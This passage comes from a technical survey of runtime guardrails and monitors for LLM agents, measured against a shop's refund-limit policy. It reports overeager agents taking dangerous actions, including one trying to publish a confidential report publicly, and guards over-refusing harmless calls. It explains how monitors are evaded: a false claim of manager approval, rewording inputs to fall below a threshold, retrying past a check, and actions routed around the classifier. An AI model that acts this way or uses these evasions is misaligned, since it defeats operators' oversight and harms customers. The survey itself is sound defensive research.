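When *q* is small, the share of blocks that are correct depends mostly on the false-block rate, *f*. Perfect detection would raise that share only to about 10%. For half the blocks to be correct at 85% detection, the shop would need a false-block rate below 0.9%. At TS-Guard's AgentDojo rates, only about one block in nine would be correct.

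If an operator spends two minutes reviewing each block, 976 blocks take more than 32 hours, or about one working day for four people. Only about one in eleven blocks is a real violation, so reviewers soon learn that "release" is nearly always the right answer. They never see the fifteen forbidden calls that weren't blocked.

If calls are blocked without review, customers bear the consequences of false blocks. An agent that makes 20 compliant calls in a task would have an 85% chance of at least one false block, if the errors were independent. In Ray's live runs, a gate using the 3B model cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 in 949 runs, but it blocked 78% of all calls. In the office-work tasks, where no attack had succeeded even without the gate, the agent's success rate fell from 26% to 16%.

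### Classifiers that approve a coding agent's actions

Coding agents have provided a large-scale test of both human approval and its automated replacement. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask the user by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are harmless, so a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they read those more closely.

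Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had a vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had less to lose than people working on their own projects, so these figures may understate how careful those people are. But if the shop's operators refused at the same 13.6% rate, they would release about 73 of the 85 forbidden calls that the guardrail had correctly blocked.

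Auto mode replaces the person with what Anthropic calls a classifier. The classifier is a general model, initially Claude Sonnet 4.6, with a long prompt of rules, so it also resembles a second LLM that interprets a policy. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so the agent can't argue for its action, and removes tool results because injected text would arrive there. A fast check answers yes or no, and a slower one reasons about whatever the fast check flags.

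| Anthropic's test | Fast check only | Both checks |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, in 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, in 52 real cases of an overeager agent | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data theft missed, in 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second check greatly reduces false blocks but increases misses. In the example where 1 call in 100 is forbidden, detecting 83% of forbidden calls and wrongly blocking 0.4% of allowed ones would make about two blocks in three correct, compared with fewer than one in ten before. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%.

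In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request hasn't agreed to a forced overwrite of its history. Anthropic tried to fix this by changing the prompt, but found no change that helped more than it hurt.

In the August comparison, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic then made it the default on several plans, and by 12 November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on all of them, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends personally reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems.

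BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* gives a second-hand account of a much less favourable result, from a stress test with 128 scenarios that varied how specific the request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions (81%) and blocked 20% of the harmless ones. Another Claude model did the labelling, with human checks. The scenarios were harder than ordinary work, so the miss rate doesn't transfer to daily use. Of the 115 missed actions, 51 never reached the classifier, because auto mode lets some actions through without a check, including edits to files inside the project. No improvement in the model would have caught those 51.

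OpenAI's equivalent for Codex also uses a separate model, but only to review actions that would leave the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of a typical 10,000 actions, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which denied 7. On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections in three attack categories. Its 99% approval rate shows that it rarely interrupts anyone, but calculating a false-block rate would also require knowing how many of the 7 denials were mistaken.

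### What an auditor can do with a score

An auditor who has the model's weights, the prompt and the exact input can recompute a score and confirm that it exceeded the threshold. A test on labelled cases gives error rates with a margin of uncertainty. Ray's paper also derives a statistical limit on misses, which holds if future violations resemble the ones used to set the threshold. This method needs enough data. With AgentDojo's 35 violations and a 5% target, each of 23 models could meet the limit only by blocking everything.

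None of this establishes what the classifier will do with a particular new call, and an attacker who can keep rewording an input will often find a version that scores below the threshold. A score of 0.83 also doesn't show which fact produced it. Llama Guard's category code narrows this down a little. TS-Guard's written analysis is easier to follow, but it is also generated text and may not reflect what determined the verdict. If the shop's customer complains a month later, "$450, no approval on record" is a better answer than "unsafe, 0.83".

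Updates make the problem worse. If the shop raises its limit from $200 to $250, only decisions on totals between those amounts can change. Retraining a classifier can change any decision, in either direction, and so can changes that leave the weights alone. When Jing and colleagues changed the prompt and output format of one reviewing model, 13 more lawful requests went through. The improved total alone would not have shown that 2 requests that had previously passed no longer did, one of them a refund under a valid delegation.

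In July 2026, a new prompt for OpenAI's Codex reviewer made it treat ordinary uploads to private code repositories as data theft, according to *The Guardian False-Positive Crisis* (2026), a commentator's article. OpenAI restored the old version four days later.

Jing and colleagues recommend keeping a fixed list of lawful requests that must still succeed after every change. The shop could do this by replaying old refund calls through a new version before switching to it. It would also have to keep the old version to reproduce past decisions.

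### Meanings that no one wrote a predicate for

A classifier can catch things that a list of explicit rules would miss. In one incident at Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. The classifier in auto mode blocked the attempt. A rule against that site would not have covered the many others like it, and would often have blocked acceptable uploads. This upload was wrong because the report was confidential and the site was public.

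Classifiers also handle disguised commands better than the text patterns in AgentSpec's code rules. Auto mode instructs its classifier to judge what a command would do, even when a script assembles the command from pieces. Developers can also use a classifier's score as an input to an explicit rule.

### Calls B and D

Call B, the $450 refund without approval, would probably pass Llama Guard because it fits none of the model's 14 categories. The shop could add a category for unapproved refunds above $200, but the classifier would still need the order's refund total and the approval record. Once the harness has fetched those, a line of code can check the rule without error, so a classifier can't be more accurate.

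In call D the customer writes that a manager has approved the refund. This resembles a test in which Ray added a 16-token claim of administrator preapproval to each AgentDojo violation. At a fixed threshold, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 models tested. Auto mode's design would not help the shop here, because it treats the user's messages as the source of authority, and the shop's user is the customer. TS-Guard checks for harmful requests and for instructions injected by third parties, and the customer's false claim is neither.

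## GuardAgent and ShieldAgent: a second LLM that interprets the rules

Llama Guard can't apply the refund rule because the rule isn't about the subject of a text. A general-purpose LLM can read the rule as the shop wrote it and judge whether a proposed call complies. AgentSpec's self-examination uses the model that proposed the action for this check, whereas GuardAgent and ShieldAgent use a separate one. Both also run code, so working out which parts of a verdict come from a model takes some care.

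### GuardAgent writes a new program for each check

Xiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *GuardAgent*, had an LLM translate safety requests into programs. The developer supplies the request in ordinary language, a description of the agent to protect, and a toolbox of Python functions. A check runs like this:

1. GuardAgent retrieves similar past cases from its memory to use as examples.
2. An LLM writes a plan. It picks out the parts of the request that concern this user and the parts of the agent's log that matter for the request.
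3. The LLM turns the plan into Python code that calls functions from the toolbox.
4. A Python interpreter runs the code, which returns a verdict and the reasons for it. If the code crashes, an LLM tries to repair it.

In the hospital test, the toolbox function compares a list of data the user may access with a list of data the agent needs. The comparison is exact, but the LLM fills in both lists. If it puts a forbidden database on the permitted list, the code runs without error and returns the wrong verdict.

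The researchers tested GuardAgent on 316 questions that physicians, nurses and administrators might ask a hospital agent, and on 200 web tasks with six rules, such as no car rental without a driving licence. These are the results with GPT-4:

| Where the rules were | Correct verdicts, hospital | Correct verdicts, web | Forbidden hospital requests caught with the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the agent's own prompt | 81.0% | 77.5% | 50.0% |
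| In the prompt of a second LLM | 97.5% | 82.5% | 67.9% |
| In GuardAgent | 98.7% | 90.0% | 97.5% |

On the web tasks, GuardAgent with GPT-4 blocked no permitted actions but missed 20 of the 100 forbidden ones. It did worst on a rule about films, music and video, because the LLM didn't identify the rule as relevant to some requests. The code can't correct this error, since it never tests rules that the LLM hasn't identified as relevant. With Llama 3.3 70B, GuardAgent missed only 6 forbidden actions but wrongly blocked about 8 permitted ones.

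GuardAgent examined the hospital agent's log after the agent had already queried the database, so it could only withhold the answer. That is enough to keep a record confidential, but a check at that point would be too late to stop an action such as a refund.

### ShieldAgent weighs rules against one another

*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) interprets the policy earlier, before deployment. GPT-4o extracts rules from policy documents and writes them in linear temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. It then splits vague rules and merges duplicates. Human experts can review the result, and software groups the rules by the type of action they govern.

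When the agent proposes an action, ShieldAgent retrieves the rules for that type of action. Each rule contains predicates, such as "the user has confirmed". ShieldAgent plans how to check whether each predicate is true by searching the agent's history, calling content-moderation services and using two small models trained to answer such questions. It then generates code to check each rule formally.

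A broken rule doesn't automatically block the action. Each rule has a weight, learned from labelled examples. Let *S*₁ be the total weight of the rules satisfied if the action goes ahead, and *S*₀ the total if it does not. The probability assigned to going ahead is

*P* = e^*S*₁ / (e^*S*₁ + e^*S*₀),

and ShieldAgent allows the action if *P* − (1 − *P*) ≥ *ε*, where the developer chooses *ε*.

Suppose the refund rule has weight 2 and *ε* is 0. For call B, the $450 refund without approval, *S*₁ = 0 and *S*₀ = 2, so *P* is about 0.12 and ShieldAgent blocks the refund. Suppose instead that the customer wants the $450 for a broken lamp, and the shop's promise of same-day refunds for damaged goods has weight 3. Then *S*₁ = 3 and *S*₀ = 2, so *P* rises to 0.73 and ShieldAgent allows the refund without a manager's approval.

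Chen and colleagues use weights because some extracted rules are inaccurate, and treating every rule as absolute would cause many false blocks. Weighting is reasonable for a long policy that GPT-4o has translated, but it is a poor fit for a spending limit. Giving the refund rule an infinite weight would make it absolute.

The researchers compared four guards on their own benchmark of web agents under attack. The ranges cover two types of attack:

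| Guard | Correct verdicts | False blocks | Broken rules correctly named | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o given the whole policy | 73–76% | 7–8% | 32% | 6–7 |
| GPT-4o asked about each rule in turn | 82% | 15–18% | 69–75% | 75–80 |
| GuardAgent | 81–85% | 11–14% | 56–70% | 59–62 |
| ShieldAgent | 90–92% | 4–6% | 88–93% | 31–34 |

ShieldAgent's results were less impressive when it supervised a live web agent and gave it feedback. On GitLab, a site for managing code, the share of completed tasks that complied with policy rose substantially, from 22.8% to 50.7%, but about half of the completed tasks still broke a rule.

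These timings come from 2024 models, and faster models would reduce them. But half a minute is long compared with AgentSpec's few milliseconds. Mou and colleagues consider both ShieldAgent and AGrail, another guard from 2025, too slow to check every tool call. AGrail also adapts its rules while it runs, according to *SAFETY SENTRY*. An auditor would therefore need the rules in force at the time of a decision to reproduce it.

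### Which steps are fixed

Researchers classify these systems in conflicting ways. *SAFETY SENTRY* describes GuardAgent as compiling policies into executable checks, while Mou and colleagues describe it as relying on manually specified rules. Chen and colleagues object that it relies on the model's internal knowledge. Each description fits a different step:

| Step | GuardAgent | ShieldAgent |
|---|---|---|
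| Interpreting the policy | LLM, anew for each check | GPT-4o, once in advance |
| Choosing the rules that apply | LLM | Lookup by type of action |
| Establishing the facts | LLM reads the log and writes values into code | Mostly trained models and moderation services |
| Applying the rule | Fixed function, called from newly written code | Newly written code and a formal checking tool |
| Reaching the verdict | Output of the program | Fixed formula with learned weights |

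GuardAgent's toolbox and ShieldAgent's formula always return the same output for the same inputs, so a developer can test them in advance. But models supply many of those inputs at runtime, and proving that the formal check is correct would not establish that an input such as `user_confirmed` is true.

### PolicyGuard: a checklist and the whole conversation

Unlike GuardAgent, *PolicyGuard* leaves the verdict to the LLM. In advance, an LLM turns the written policy into a checklist for each tool that changes data. When the agent proposes a call to one of these tools, a second LLM reads the whole conversation, the original policy and the checklist. It marks each item as met or not met, then either allows the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing.

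The argument for this design is that a call alone often doesn't contain enough information. Let *A* be the proposed call, *H* the history before it, and *p*(*H*, *A*) the probability that the call complies. Compared with a guard that sees the history, the best possible guard that sees only the call has an extra mean squared error of

E[Var(*p*(*H*, *A*) | *A*)].

For example, suppose half of a set of identical booking calls follow the customer's explicit "yes" and half do not. Then *p* is 1 for one half and 0 for the other, its variance is 0.25, and a guard that sees only the call can only guess. The same problem arises with refund calls A and C, which can both be for $150 on the same order.

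The researchers classified 29 of the airline policy's 43 requirements as depending on dialogue or on earlier database reads. This somewhat overstates the case against coded checks, because by their own classification 10 of the 29 need only a database record, which a coded check can fetch. The other 19 depend at least partly on the conversation, for example on whether the agent offered insurance.

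PolicyGuard increased the share of τ²-bench airline tasks that agents completed correctly in all four trials. The comparison includes ToolGuard, a set of Python checks generated from the same policy:

| Agent | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard blocked 71% to 79% of the calls that would have changed data, compared with 37% to 58% for PolicyGuard. This is evidence against ToolGuard's checks more than against code-based checks in general, since Reddy and colleagues' cancellation gate, which is also code, made no false blocks on the airline tasks.

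Part of PolicyGuard's gain comes from having a separate verifier. When GPT-5.4 reviewed its own calls with the same policy and checklist, it reached 50%, compared with 58% with PolicyGuard. But the gains outside the airline domain were tiny, with one more reliably completed task out of 114 in each of retail and telecom.

The checklist contains mistakes. The researchers compared it with the policy by hand and found 34 requirements stated exactly, eight stated partially and one missing. The checklist also gave some passengers three free bags instead of four. PolicyGuard keeps the original policy in the prompt, so the LLM could notice such errors, but it isn't guaranteed to.

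### AgentPolicyForge: many guards, the same proposed calls

Most of these systems come with their own tests, which makes the systems hard to compare. In *AgentPolicyForge* (October 2026), Shang, Du and colleagues tested a range of guards on the same proposed calls. They used simulated applications with working tools and databases, and wrote policies by filling in templates. For example, the template "each operation must not exceed a limit" becomes a $500 limit on transfers.

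For each test case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a request meant to lead to either a forbidden or a permitted call. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent, without seeing the policy. The researchers executed its calls and labelled them using an LLM, coded checks and human review. Every violation used a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a guard couldn't identify violations from the tool's name alone.

The main test has 1,070 episodes from applications similar to those in the training data. A second, "out-of-domain" test has 304 episodes from other groups of applications, but with the same kinds of policy. In the table, the first number in each cell is the share of threat episodes in which a violating call ran, and the second is the share of harmless episodes with a rejection:

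| Design | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no policy | 98.50% / 0% | 99.34% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, policy in its prompt | 14.77% / 8.79% | 13.16% / 9.21% |
| GPT-6-luna as guard | 16.64% / 15.14% | 13.82% / 19.08% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 as guard | 10.47% / 5.23% | 14.47% / 6.58% |
| Clef-Flash as guard | 13.46% / 12.15% | 10.53% / 13.16% |
| Phi-4 as guard | 14.95% / 28.41% | 17.11% / 31.58% |
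| PolicyGuard-4B | 32.52% / 2.80% | 28.29% / 0.66% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.63% / 3.55% | 17.11% / 1.97% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained for this task | 8.22% / 7.48% | 7.89% / 5.92% |

PolicyGuard-4B is a small trained model and a different system from PolicyGuard.

The 98% figure is high mostly because the researchers selected threat episodes in which an agent without the policy had proposed a violation. The 14.77% figure is more informative, because it means that a very capable model still broke a clear rule in its prompt in about one in seven of these episodes. The model also refused about one in eleven harmless requests.

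Adding a second LLM doesn't always work better than putting the policy in the prompt. As a guard, GPT-6-luna missed slightly more violations than Sonnet 5 did when regulating itself, and rejected many more harmless requests. Haiku 4.5, also a guard, did better on both measures in-domain but missed more violations out-of-domain. The comparison isn't quite even, because the self-regulating agent could change its plan, whereas the guards could only judge fixed calls. It also doesn't include an agent with both the policy in its prompt and a guard, which a careful company would probably want.

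The trained guard has the lowest miss rate on both tests. In each of its ten training rounds, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote new requests using a growing collection of attack strategies, and the guard was trained on a balanced set of violations and compliant calls, including ones it had misclassified.

Much of the improvement came from changing how the guard responds to calls it already marked as doubtful. The guard can return "verify" as well as "block", but in the main test, calls marked "verify" still run. If both answers stop the call, the untrained model's in-domain miss rate falls from 19.63% to 3.18%, close to the trained model's 2.99%. However, more harmless episodes are then rejected, 14.58% with the untrained model and 12.52% with the trained one. A shop that sends doubtful refunds to a manager might get much of the benefit without training.

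These results probably understate what code could do. Code can detect each of the violations from a single call and the current state, but Shang and colleagues did not compare the guards with a complete set of coded checks. They recommend using such checks when available, and intend the trained guard for policies that nobody has translated into code. The trained guard may not transfer well to other settings. On VIOLA, a separate benchmark of multi-agent systems, it wrongly stopped 12 of 18 harmless runs, though each run contained about 15 calls and one false alarm was enough to stop a run.

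The evaluation also allowed a call whenever it couldn't parse the guard's answer, which happened with only one Haiku response in each test.

### What a written reason adds to an audit

An LLM guard can explain its verdict, which is more useful to an auditor than a bare score because the explanation can include factual claims to check. For example, if the log for a refund reads "Allowed: $150, no earlier refunds on this order," an auditor who looks up the order and finds an earlier $150 refund can identify the mistake.

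A model can reach the correct verdict without correctly identifying the reason for it. In Xiang and colleagues' hospital test, GPT-4 with the rules in its prompt caught all 162 forbidden requests, but correctly identified all the restricted data in only 68% of them. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o given the whole policy gave the correct verdict about three quarters of the time, but named fewer than a third of the broken rules.

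The order in which a model writes its answer also affects whether its stated reasons can influence its decision. SAFETY SENTRY's guard writes some reasoning, then its decision, and then the reason that goes into the record, so the recorded reason can't have caused the decision. PolicyGuard completes its checklist before the verdict, so the answers can influence it. But its instructions also let it pass a call with an unmet item if the full policy does not require that item in context, so the checklist doesn't fully determine the verdict.

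GuardAgent leaves better evidence. If the developer saves the generated program along with its inputs and the toolbox, an auditor can rerun the program that actually produced the decision and get the same verdict. The auditor can also find the line that wrongly includes `diagnosis` in the list of permitted databases, but can't tell why the LLM put it there.

### Rules with no exact test

Some rules, such as "do not disclose more than the task needs", have to be interpreted case by case. Suppose a patient asks an agent to send an insurer proof of a hospital stay, and the file also contains a diagnosis, a list of medicines and a note about drinking. Whether the diagnosis belongs in the letter depends on the claim. A developer could list the permitted fields for each type of letter, but that would be a different rule, and it would fail on the first letter nobody had anticipated. An LLM can compare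 the file with the request, but it will sometimes get the answer wrong.

The same applies to rules about conversations. "Yes", "go ahead" and "fine, book the early one" can all be confirmations, while "yes, but how much is it?" is not. A keyword list will misclassify some of these replies.

A guardrail doesn't have to leave every decision to an LLM. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes JevAct, a system in which code checks dates, amounts and other facts in the tool records, and a separate model answers fixed yes-or-no questions about the conversation. JevAct treats the answer as "no" only if the model gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less. On τ²-bench's telecom tasks, all eight agents tested became more reliable. With Claude Opus 4.6, the share of tasks completed in all three runs rose from 39.5% to 80.7%. On the airline tasks, four agents improved on this measure and two got worse.

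JevAct helps make agents more reliable, but it can't serve as a hard limit. It sends a doubtful change back to the agent at most twice, and the next proposal runs without a check. An agent that kept proposing the same $450 refund would succeed on the third attempt, even if the coded part of the check had correctly rejected the first two.

### Calls C and D

Call C is a second $150 refund on an order that has already had one. GuardAgent receives the log of the current task, which won't include a refund from last week. The developer can add a function that returns the order's refund total, but the LLM still has to call it. With PolicyGuard, the shop could include an item requiring the agent to read the refund history before issuing a refund. The verifier would then find both amounts in the conversation, and current models can add them reliably, though code could also do this.

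In call D, the customer writes that a manager has approved a $450 refund. GuardAgent's LLM might write this:

```
total = order_total("A-1042") + 450
approved = True    # customer reports manager approval
print(refund_allowed(total, approved))
```

A guard that reads untrusted text can be influenced by it. If `refund_allowed` takes manager approval as an argument and the guard wrongly sets it to true, the function will apply the rule correctly and still allow the refund. ShieldAgent could make the same mistake by marking a predicate for manager approval as true when no manager has approved the refund.

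A test of PolicyGuard added a similar lie, a false claim of supervisor approval, to 24 airline tasks in which the agent should refuse. Without the claim, PolicyGuard handled all 24 correctly in every trial. With it, the number fell to 21, compared with 18 for the unprotected agent. More persistent customers may get past such defences more often. In *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated customer adapts to the agent's replies, and two runtime defences reduced failures by only 8% to 9% on average.

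A coded check can also wrongly pass call D. One of AgentPolicyForge's policy types requires approval above a set amount, but its coded check tests only whether the call's approval field is filled in. If an agent accepts the customer's claim, it can fill in that field itself, and the check will classify the $450 refund as compliant.

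## FORGE: rules that depend on what happened earlier

A checker needs the order's history to tell call C, a second $150 refund, from call A. Emails also require history, but a running total isn't enough. A `send_email` call that sends a summary to an outside address is harmless if the agent has read only a public brochure, but it may leak company secrets if the agent has read a stranger's document with hidden instructions and then opened a confidential file. With AgentSpec or the airline gates, a programmer has to code such history into a predicate. Palumbo and colleagues built FORGE to include history in the rule language itself.

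### What a monitor can achieve by stopping a program

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) set out the theory behind such monitors. It worked out which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can only halt the program. The monitor runs a security automaton, which is a set of states with permitted transitions between them. Before the program takes a step, the monitor checks whether the current state has a transition for it. If so, the automaton follows that transition and the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor halts the program. Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. Its automaton has two states, "no file read" and "file read", and the second has no transition for sending.

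For the refund rule, the state is the running total of refunds for each order. A refund that complies with the rule has a transition that adds its amount to the total, but a refund that breaks the rule, such as call C, has no transition.

Monitors of this kind can enforce only safety properties, which are policies where every violation happens at a definite point and nothing afterwards can repair it. Formally, if a run *σ* violates the policy *P*, then there is a step *i* such that

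*σ*[..*i*]*τ* ∉ *P* for every continuation *τ*,

where *σ*[..*i*] is the first *i* steps of the run. The reason is that the monitor doesn't know the future. It can't let a forbidden sequence pass in the hope that a later step will put it right, because the program may end before that step.

This rules out some policies that a shop might want. "Every customer who is owed a refund eventually gets one" is not a safety property, because the shop could still pay tomorrow, however long the customer has waited. A promise of same-day refunds is broken at a definite time, midnight, but a monitor that can only halt the agent can't enforce it, because halting the agent doesn't stop the deadline from passing. Schneider makes this point about deadlines in general.

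The monitor cannot enforce information-flow policies either, but for a different reason. Whether a secret has influenced an email depends on what the email would have said if the secret had been different, and the monitor observes only one run. It can instead enforce a stricter policy, such as forbidding the agent to send anything after reading a secret, but this also blocks harmless messages. FORGE's rules for the email example are strict in this way, and the experiments below show how much useful work such rules can block.

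### Monitors that can change what a program does

In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) studied monitors that can also suppress a program's actions, insert new ones or, in the case of edit automata, do both. These abilities help when a slightly altered run is as good as the original. In one example, cable-car passengers must show a ticket either before or after boarding. When a passenger boards without having shown one, the monitor inserts the action of showing it to the driver. If the passenger also shows it later, the extra check does no harm.

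The advantage disappears if every permitted action must go through unchanged before the next one. For a program that might attempt any sequence of actions, monitors that suppress or insert actions can then enforce only safety properties, just like monitors that halt. Ligatti and colleagues consider this standard appropriate for many interactive programs, where an action has to return a value before the program continues. An LLM agent usually works this way, because it needs the result of one tool call to choose the next.

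Ray (2026) proves a related result for tool-using agents. A gate that decides before each irreversible call can enforce a policy with no misses and no false blocks if and only if the policy is a safety property and the gate has enough memory to recognise every permitted history. Allowing the gate to substitute another action doesn't let it enforce any more policies.

Ray's example of an unenforceable policy is that every payment must eventually be followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived. A gate has to allow or block the payment immediately, so it may allow one that is never confirmed or block one that would have been. A shop could avoid the problem by redesigning the tool so that `issue_refund` only queues a payment and a second call releases it. The rule could then become "release nothing without a confirmation", which is a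 safety property.

The theorem assumes that the facts the gate uses are correct. It covers only the actions the gate allows, and blocking an action can change what the agent tries next. When Ray reran the same 389 attacked tasks with and without a gate built on a 3B model, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 only with it.

Ray also examines whether a developer can find out before deployment if a rule can ever fire. If the rule language has two counters that can go down as well as up and that rules can test for zero, no program can answer this for every policy, because such counters can simulate any computation. Ray proves that a program can always answer it for a more limited language in which totals only increase, which includes spending caps and rules like "send nothing after access is revoked". The refund rule belongs to this limited language as long as the refund total never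 falls. If the shop started subtracting refunds that failed at the bank, Ray's proof would no longer cover the rule.

### The event graph

FORGE records what an agent does as a graph. Each message, tool call and tool result is a node, and an edge from one event to another means the first may have influenced the second. A tool result depends on the call that produced it. A model's reply depends on every message the model received in the conversation.

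The graph is more informative than a chronological log. When several agents work at once, one may read a malicious web page just before another makes an unrelated payment. FORGE connects the two events only if there is a path between them, such as a message from the first agent to the second.

FORGE can't tell whether a model used a document in its input, so it assumes the model did and adds an edge. This deliberately risks unnecessary edges, which can cause false blocks, because a missing edge could hide a violation.

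FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which rules derive new facts from known ones. With shortened names, the rules for the email example are:

```
Untrusted(x) :- FromOutside(x).
Untrusted(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Untrusted(y).

Secret(x) :- FromSecretFile(x).
Secret(x) :- DependsOn(x, y), Secret(y).

Deny(a) :- ExternalSend(a), Untrusted(a), Secret(a).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and". The second line makes an event untrusted if it depends on an untrusted event. This rule is recursive (it uses `Untrusted` to define `Untrusted`), so the label spreads along a path of any length. Security researchers call this taint tracking. The last line blocks an email to an outsider if the email carries both labels.

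In the example of the vendor's document, the labels spread like this:

| Event | Untrusted? | Secret? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The user asks for the summary | No | No |
| 2. The agent asks to read the vendor's document | No | No |
| 3. The document arrives, with the hidden instruction | Yes | No |
| 4. The agent asks to read a confidential file | Yes | No |
| 5. The file arrives | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The agent proposes an email to an outside address | Yes | Yes |

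FORGE blocks the email at event 6. It doesn't have to identify the hidden instruction as an attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker. If the agent hadn't read the confidential file, the email would carry only the first label, and FORGE would allow it.

The rule also blocks some harmless emails. After event 5, even a one-line reply thanking the vendor would carry both labels. The rule permits some harmful emails too, such as when the agent misunderstands its user and sends a confidential file to an outsider without having read anything untrusted.

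### How FORGE decides on one action

When an agent proposes a tool call, FORGE takes these steps:

1. It suspends the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the rule engine has received every event on which that message depends.
3. It collects the facts about the call, the verified identity of whoever the agent is acting for, and the relevant part of the graph.
4. The rule engine derives everything that follows from these facts.
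5. If the result includes `Deny`, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. If it includes `Allow` but not `Deny`, the call runs. If it includes neither, a default chosen by the developer applies.

Datalog evaluation on a finite set of facts always finishes and gives a single answer. An auditor with the saved facts and the version of the rules that was used can rerun the evaluation and get the same verdict, along with the facts behind it.

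Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. This is safe for approvals, because a missing record means no approval. But FORGE also treats a file as public if nobody has labelled it confidential, which is dangerous if the file contains secrets.

### Totals, approvals and order

The shop's refund rule could look like this:

```
Deny(a) :-
  is_tool(a, "issue_refund"),
  o = tool_arg(a, "order"),
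  earlier = sum v : { PaidRefund(_, o, v) },
  total = earlier + tool_arg(a, "amount"),
  total > 200,
  not ApprovalCovers(o, total).
```

The underscore stands for the refund's identifier. Datalog stores facts as a set, so without the identifier, two $150 refunds on the same order would be a single fact, and the sum would be too low.

This stops call C only if the shop supplies the `PaidRefund` facts from its order database, because the event graph covers only one session. For a simple total, FORGE's graph therefore adds little to the AgentSpec predicate, although a reviewer can now read the sum and the limit in the rule itself. Two simultaneous refunds could still both pass, because neither depends on the other, so the payment function has to lock the order. Agents often batch calls. In FORGE's airline tests, about a third of the turns with tool calls had several.

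The graph is more useful for call D, where the customer writes that a manager has approved $450. A FORGE rule can require the approval to be a particular kind of event. In a demonstration with OpenClaw, data about an unreleased product reaches a client only if the graph contains a result from the tool that records a vice-president's approval. A customer's message is a different kind of event, so it can't satisfy the rule however it is worded. But the demonstration checks the tool's result for the text "approved", which also appears in "not approved", so the shop should test a structured field instead.

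Rules can also require steps in a certain order. In a demonstration with Copilot Chat, a coding agent in Microsoft's VS Code editor, FORGE blocked the agent from publishing code until a security scan had passed for every edit. A scan counts for an edit only if it depends on that edit, so the agent can't scan first and change the code afterwards. The agent wrote a search page with a security hole that its own tests didn't catch. FORGE blocked the upload, the scanner found the hole, and the agent fixed it.

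FORGE can check web requests as well as tool calls, which could help with call E, where the refund goes through the general payment tool. If the refund tool and the general payment tool send payments to the same processor through a library that FORGE covers, one rule can check the requests from both. The rule would still need a way to recognise a payment as a refund, such as matching the account to the customer's order.

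### What the guarantee depends on

FORGE guarantees, under two conditions, that an action never runs if the rules derive a denial for it. The first is complete mediation, which means that every action must pass through FORGE. FORGE wraps the functions that run tools in agent frameworks such as LangChain and the functions that send web requests in two common Python libraries. It does not check actions that take any other route.

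The second condition is faithful observation, which means the facts must accurately describe the events, their dependencies and the identities involved. FORGE's rule engine verifies identities itself, using certificates, login tokens or keys, so an agent can't simply claim to be acting for a manager.

The argument for FORGE's guarantee is that the algorithm never releases a call once the rules derive a denial. This argument is weaker than the computer-checked proofs behind Agenra's core, because a programming mistake in FORGE could still break the guarantee.

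A Datalog rule can call outside functions, including an LLM, which weakens the guarantee because the LLM can make mistakes. In the OpenClaw demonstration, a manager's agent asks a personal agent whether Alex is free this week. The first reply mentions doctor's appointments and stress over a client. A rule calls an LLM to check whether the reply gives reasons for Alex being busy, and FORGE blocks the reply. The second reply gives only times. If the LLM had overlooked a cleverly worded reason, the private details would have gone out even though the rule engine worked as designed. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge this risk but haven't measured how often it would happen under attack.

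### Results for emails, airline customers and drug data

The researchers first tested the email scenario with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025. With only an instruction not to leak data, the agent sent secret merger plans to the attacker in all five trials. With rules like those above, FORGE blocked all six attempts to send them, and the agent still completed an ordinary email task in all five trials. These results mainly confirm that the software applies a fixed rule correctly, since five trials are far too few to estimate how a model behaves.

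For τ²-bench, the customer-service benchmark, they wrote several dozen rules for each of the airline and retail domains. All agents also had the policy in their prompts. The table gives airline results over four trials per task:

| Agent | Success rate, prompt only | Success rate with FORGE | All four trials correct, prompt only | All four trials correct with FORGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.5% | 86.0% | 64% | 72% |
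| GPT-5.2 | 63.0% | 77.5% | 34% | 62% |
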